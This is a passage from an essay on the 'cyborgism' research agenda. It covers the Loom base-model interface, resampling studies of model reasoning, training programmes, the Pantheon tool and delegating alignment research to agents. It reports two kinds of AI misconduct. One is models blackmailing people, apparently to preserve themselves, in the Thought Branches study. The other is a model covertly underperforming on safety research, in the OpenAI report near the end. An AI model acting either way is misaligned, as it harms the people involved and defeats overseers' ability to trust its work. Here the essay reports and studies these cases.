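The correct answer to one question was the actress Robin Tunney. This was the most likely answer until the model wrote "Mia", after which nearly all the continuations ended with Mia Sara. For example, if "Robin" had a probability of 60% and led to the right answer 90% of the time, while "Mia" had a probability of 40% and led to it 5% of the time, the formula would give a 56% chance of a right answer before the choice (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) and only 5% after the model wrote "Mia".

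Other forks came in less obvious places, such as an opening bracket in arithmetic. The method took about a million tokens per answer, so the team analysed only 30 questions per task. Bigelow and colleagues cite janus's 2021 post about Loom, alongside a story by Jorge Luis Borges, for the image of text as a branching tree, but they do not credit the post with their method.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, apply resampling to whole sentences in the reasoning that newer models write before answering. For each sentence, they generate 100 continuations and compare the final answers with those reached when the model writes something different in its place. In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20. In its thirteenth sentence, it proposed converting the number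 to decimal, and the chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Across the problems, sentences in which the model planned or reconsidered earlier steps had more influence than calculations. The paper cites *Forking Paths* but not Loom.

Resampling can also correct a reader's natural conclusion from a striking passage. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied a scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to save themselves. Some of the models wrote that their survival mattered more than ethics. When the researchers regenerated the text until no such statement remained, the models' decisions hardly changed, while sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. A person who found one of the statements about survival in Loom would probably keep it and take it for the motive.

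The same study gives some support to janus's way of steering. janus had long preferred choosing among a model's completions to writing text themselves, partly because their own sentences could spoil the flow. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting thoughts such as doubts or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences made little difference, but sentences selected from the model's own completions at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

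Resampling works only where a model's results vary. Bogdan and colleagues used problems their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, which shows that post-training had not removed all the useful variety. Researchers also have to know what to count, and nobody would have measured how often a narrator walks out of a story until someone noticed it happening. Loom is well suited to finding such a pattern, though resampling is the better way to check it.

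### The strain of long sessions

Exploring a model this way takes many hours of reading, which can be hard on the reader. Flipnash, the commenter on *Cyborgism* who had lost the boundary between their own thoughts and the generated text, also warned that long sessions could keep people up as video games do, especially people who felt burdened by the world's problems. Exhaustion, they added, combined badly with a model's hallucinations. They advised steering the text towards solutions and leaving branches that led to despair.

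janus agreed, and expected the experience to become more enthralling and more troubling as models improved. Alignment researchers had a particular reason for distress, since they would be immersing themselves in a technology that they feared might destroy the world. janus thought that only psychologically healthy and resilient people should work this way.

Another commenter thought that talking to a language model for hours was dangerous in itself. janus replied that a base model in Loom was less likely than a chatbot to cause emotional attachment, because it did not present one stable character. janus saw a risk that people would use Loom to escape the real world, but guessed that most people who came to it for alignment research would stay useful, partly because the experience was disturbing as well as fun and kept reminding them why alignment mattered.

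janus did not think that their own long use had harmed them. That is reassuring only up to a point, because people who find the work too hard tend to stop and are less likely to write about it. Flipnash had built a similar system, using the version-control program git to keep track of branches, and had shelved it.

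## What came of the proposal after 2023

*Cyborgism* proposed building more tools like Loom and training alignment researchers to use them. The training began within months at MATS, which pairs newcomers to the field with research mentors, and at AI Safety Camp, which puts them into temporary teams.

### Training people to use Loom

janus and Kees joined MATS as mentors in the summer of 2023. According to Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, the main research phase had 60 participants and 15 mentors, and one of the programme's nine workshops was called "Exploring base models with Loom".

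Participants gave their mentors an average rating of 8.0 out of 10. Mentors rated how keen they were for each participant's research to continue, and gave 94% of participants a 7 or higher. But these figures combine mentors from a dozen research agendas, so they are of almost no use for judging how cyborgism went. About a third of the final projects involved testing or demonstrating what models do, and a fifth involved working out what models compute internally.

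AI Safety Camp left a clearer record in *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), a guide by Kees and two writers who go by ukc10014 and Jozdien. The camp's team wanted a firmer basis for its hunches about language models, which it hoped to get by working with models, recording what happened, and making tools and data that others could use. The team also hoped to produce a library of prompts for fiction, philosophy and alignment, so that people who knew those subjects would not have to spend hours getting something useful from a model.

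According to the guide, some of the team used Loom to generate five to ten completions at each step near the start of a tree, then only one or two after a few levels. A choice between two completions supplies at most one bit of information, so most of the steering happened near the beginning. If a promising branch became dull, they could raise the temperature or ask for more completions.

Cost was one reason to choose less often, because the model rereads the whole branch with every request. If a branch is 2,000 tokens long and the user wants 500 more, a single request makes the model read 2,000 tokens. Ten requests for 50 tokens each let the user choose ten times instead of once, but the model then reads 22,250 tokens in total, about eleven times as many.

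The guide also distinguishes "variance friendly" subjects from "variance hostile" ones. In a story, an odd turn can seem intentional, and the model keeps writing a decent story. In a scientific paper, a single false claim can make the text resemble a bad paper, and the model then continues it as one. This is a serious drawback in a research tool, and it may help explain why janus produced much more fiction than alignment work with Loom.

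The team tried moral philosophy, which is somewhere in between, since a reader may want several answers to the same question. ukc10014 also wrote two posts called "Philosophical Cyborg", the first with Kees and Roman Leventov.

Users still had to know their subject well enough to write a prompt likely to draw out a good answer, notice invented facts and contradictions, and think of the next question. The guide treats this as close to an advantage, because it leaves the planning to the person. But it also means Loom helps experienced researchers most, and both programmes mainly taught newcomers.

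The later posts in the *Cyborgism* series attracted little discussion. On the Alignment Forum, a smaller sister site of LessWrong, the original proposal has 20 comments and the five posts that followed it have none.

### How surveys of the field listed it

Since 2023, a yearly survey on LessWrong has tried to list everyone working on technical AI safety. In the first one, Gavin estimated, with a question mark, that cyborgism had six full-time staff, and he did not know who funded it. The survey listed the proposal and work on role play as the year's outputs. The only criticism it listed came from the proposal's own authors.

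OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was preparing to hand alignment research over to AI systems, had about 30 staff and roughly $100 million of computing power, according to Gavin's entry on the team. Cyborgism, a competing plan for using AI in alignment research, was never tried with comparable resources.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists the estimated number of staff working on cyborgism as a question mark and the funder as still unknown. The only output it lists is a program called Pantheon.

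The next edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, has a list of agendas that published nothing that year and a "graveyard" of inactive ones. Cyborgism is on neither list, but this is weak evidence about its status, because the team spent only about two hours on each entry and warns against reading much into omissions. The entry on using existing models to improve and align later ones lists 12 outputs and gives its funder as most of the industry. Work on delegating alignment research thus continued after OpenAI's Superalignment team, the team best known for the idea, had ended without a named successor.

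Conjecture, where several people had helped develop the proposal, took a different direction. The 2023 survey describes it as working, with perhaps 11 staff, on "cognitive emulation", which means limiting AI systems to something like human reasoning. By 2025 Arb Research could find no public safety research from that project either. Conjecture's own loom, Bonsai, still belonged to the company when *The Compleat Cybornaut* appeared.

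Surveys like these count posts and papers, so they would mostly not show Loom's effect if it mainly changed how a few people thought about language models, as janus had said of their own use. But the second half of the plan was to train many researchers, and the effects of that should have been easier to detect.

People have since used the label for other things. LessWrong's *Cyborgism* page now includes posts on interface design, the psychology of language models and even brain emulation, mostly by people who had no part in the original proposal.

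### Pantheon

Kees and Sofia Vanhanen released Pantheon in July 2024 as part of the cyborgism project. In Pantheon, the model comments on what a person writes, whereas in Loom the person reads the model's text and chooses among its outputs.

*Pantheon Interface* (Kees and Vanhanen, 2024) describes an interface in which the user types short thoughts one at a time, as in a diary, and carries on without waiting for a reply. AI characters called daemons read along and add questions or remarks. For example, a researcher might write that a test for deception keeps raising false alarms, and a daemon might ask what the false alarms have in common. The daemons are meant to prompt thoughts the user would not have had alone.

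A daemon can read the user's earlier thoughts but not any comments, even its own. The user can go back to any thought and start a new branch, so the thoughts still form a tree, but the person has written it.

This partly addresses the worry about who is steering. In Loom, each completion the user keeps becomes part of the text the model reads next, so a slant can build up over many steps. In Pantheon, a slanted comment can influence later comments only if it changes what the user writes. It can still change what the user thinks, which is the purpose of the program.

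Kees and Vanhanen call Loom "LLM-centered" because the user does most of the adapting. Loom users avoid writing much themselves, so they don't disturb the model's natural behaviour, and they learn to work in settings that most people find unintuitive. *Cyborgism* had recommended this attitude, suggesting that people act as research assistants to the model. Pantheon is meant to be "human-centered". The model does the unnatural task of commenting on someone's notes, and the user can concentrate on their own problem.

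Loom is better for finding out how a model behaves, because a daemon follows fixed instructions and shows very little of what the model would do otherwise. But a daemon may be more useful to someone who is stuck on a problem of their own and doesn't want to give half their attention to managing a model.

Pantheon's developers also had to give up most of their plans for base models. They spent a lot of time writing prompts for base-model characters with interesting or useful personalities, and some worked fairly well. But when given the user's text, which looked nothing like the prompt, the characters always ended up producing nonsense. The daemons therefore run on a post-trained chat model, GPT-4o by default, and a base model only predicts what the user will write next.

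That counts against part of the 2023 plan, in which Kees and janus argued that people should adapt to base models and leave the models as they are. When one of them set out to build a tool that required less of its users, the base model was no longer good enough for the main job.

Each default daemon lists many possible responses, narrows them down in later steps, and shows the user only the one it selects. This is a small version of the automatic selection that *Cyborgism* had warned about. The selection favours surprising comments because mode collapse otherwise tends to make chat models give the same stock responses.

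One user looked at the discarded ideas and thought many were better than the ones the daemons had selected. Plain follow-up questions would have helped, but they had scored too low on surprise. One of the developers replied that they often felt the same. Loom would have shown the user every candidate, but the user would have had to read them all.

Kees and Vanhanen had no particular use in mind for Pantheon. They had used it for brainstorming, journaling, learning new topics and keeping a work log, and found it especially helpful for starting on an empty page. These are their own impressions, and none of the examples is specifically about alignment. They made the code public because they expected little harm from it, and told a reader that they would mostly be moving on to other projects.

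### Later looms

Loom's documentation, by socketteer, describes the public version as experimental, unstable and poorly documented. *The Compleat Cybornaut* lists a few alternatives and predicts that people will eventually settle on one public successor. So far they have kept building new alternatives, including a plugin for the note-taking program Obsidian and the separate program Tapestry Loom.

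The public version of Loom can also use models that run on the user's own computer. The example in the documentation is a small version of Meta's Llama 3. Users therefore no longer depend on OpenAI for a base model, as they did when the company moved to withdraw code-davinci-002. However, a model that fits on a home computer is much weaker than the best ones.

In June 2026 a developer named Clément made coloom, in which people and models can add to the same tree. He planned it with one of Anthropic's Claude models, and another built the backend in a day. The first tree made in coloom, *First Cloth*, was a software test meant only to show that the program had recorded the probabilities. Clément wrote the opening line, GPT-4-base wrote two continuations, and Claude added four words to the end of one of them.

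coloom illustrates how much had changed. Building tools was half of the 2023 plan, and by 2026 an AI agent could do much of that work in a day. coloom also departs from the principle that only the person steers. Claude contributed very little to the first tree, but a program that lets a model add text could easily let it choose branches too.

The later looms are useful for writing, since people can develop a story, keep the branches they like and come back to the others. They are also useful for getting to know a model, which is how MATS presented Loom in its workshop. There is much less evidence that they have helped with alignment research, and most of it is still janus's own account from 2023. The number of looms and their GitHub stars show that the idea appeals to programmers, but not whether it has improved anyone's research.

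### Delegating research to agents in 2026

While more looms were being built, agents became far more capable. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In March 2025 this was about an hour on METR's tasks, which largely involve software. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. On a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, public models had reached up to 27 hours.

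That is more than three working days. A researcher using Loom would have to make a choice every paragraph or so, whereas an agent can do the whole task while the researcher does something else. Whether this saves time depends mainly on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a task would take a person t hours, an agent succeeds with probability s, and checking one attempt takes r hours. If the researcher has the agent try again until it succeeds, they will spend r/s hours checking on average, so delegation saves time when

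r/s < t

For a 27-hour task with even odds of success, each check has to take less than 13.5 hours. Checking a program with a pass-or-fail test takes minutes. An argument that some training method is safe could take as long to check as to write, in which case the researcher gains nothing. The formula also assumes that repeated attempts are independent and that the check catches every failure.

METR's results weaken the practical case for cyborgism. *Cyborgism* argued that assistants would be useful only for narrow tasks until developers fixed two problems: models became incoherent over long texts and did not reliably pursue a goal. Kees and janus correctly expected developers to fix these problems. But once agents could do days of programming, the 2023 doubt that a model could take over even a third of a researcher's work no longer looked reasonable, at least for research that consists largely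 of programming.

The argument from variety, that a person can pick the best of many completions, is also somewhat weaker now. When a computer can check an agent's answers, it can pick among them too. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, five independent attempts have a 97% chance of including at least one success, and nobody has to read the failures.

Avoiding agents also achieves little. AI companies have built them anyway, so a researcher who uses only base models in 2026 gives up a great deal of help and barely slows anything down.

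Other parts of the argument hold up better. METR found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but alignment researchers often disagree about what a good answer would look like. Answers to such questions are slow to check, so a tool that helps a person think may be more useful than one that delivers a finished answer. Kees and janus also predicted that agents would be very useful but not yet dangerous for only a short time. Tenfold growth in a year fits that prediction, although METR's figure measures what agents can do and not how dangerous they are.

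The same month, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. This supports a warning in *Cyborgism* that whatever a researcher gets from a model trained to act as an agent will be shaped by that agent's preferences and biases. It also means that delegation takes more effort than the formula suggests, because slightly worse work is easy to miss and looking for it requires checking everything more closely.

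The researcher would not necessarily do better with Loom. A base model has no settled attitude towards safety research, so it is less likely to hold back in this way, but that helps little if it cannot do the task.

Researchers can also combine the two approaches. *The Compleat Cybornaut* suggested using a base model to generate many research directions and a post-trained model to pursue the best ones. This still makes sense in 2026, with an agent as the post-trained model. The person would still decide which question to study, because mistakes there are serious and hard to detect, and the agent would write the code and run the experiments. The base model's role is uncertain, since agents can propose research directions too, and a researcher might get equally good ideas by asking one for a list.
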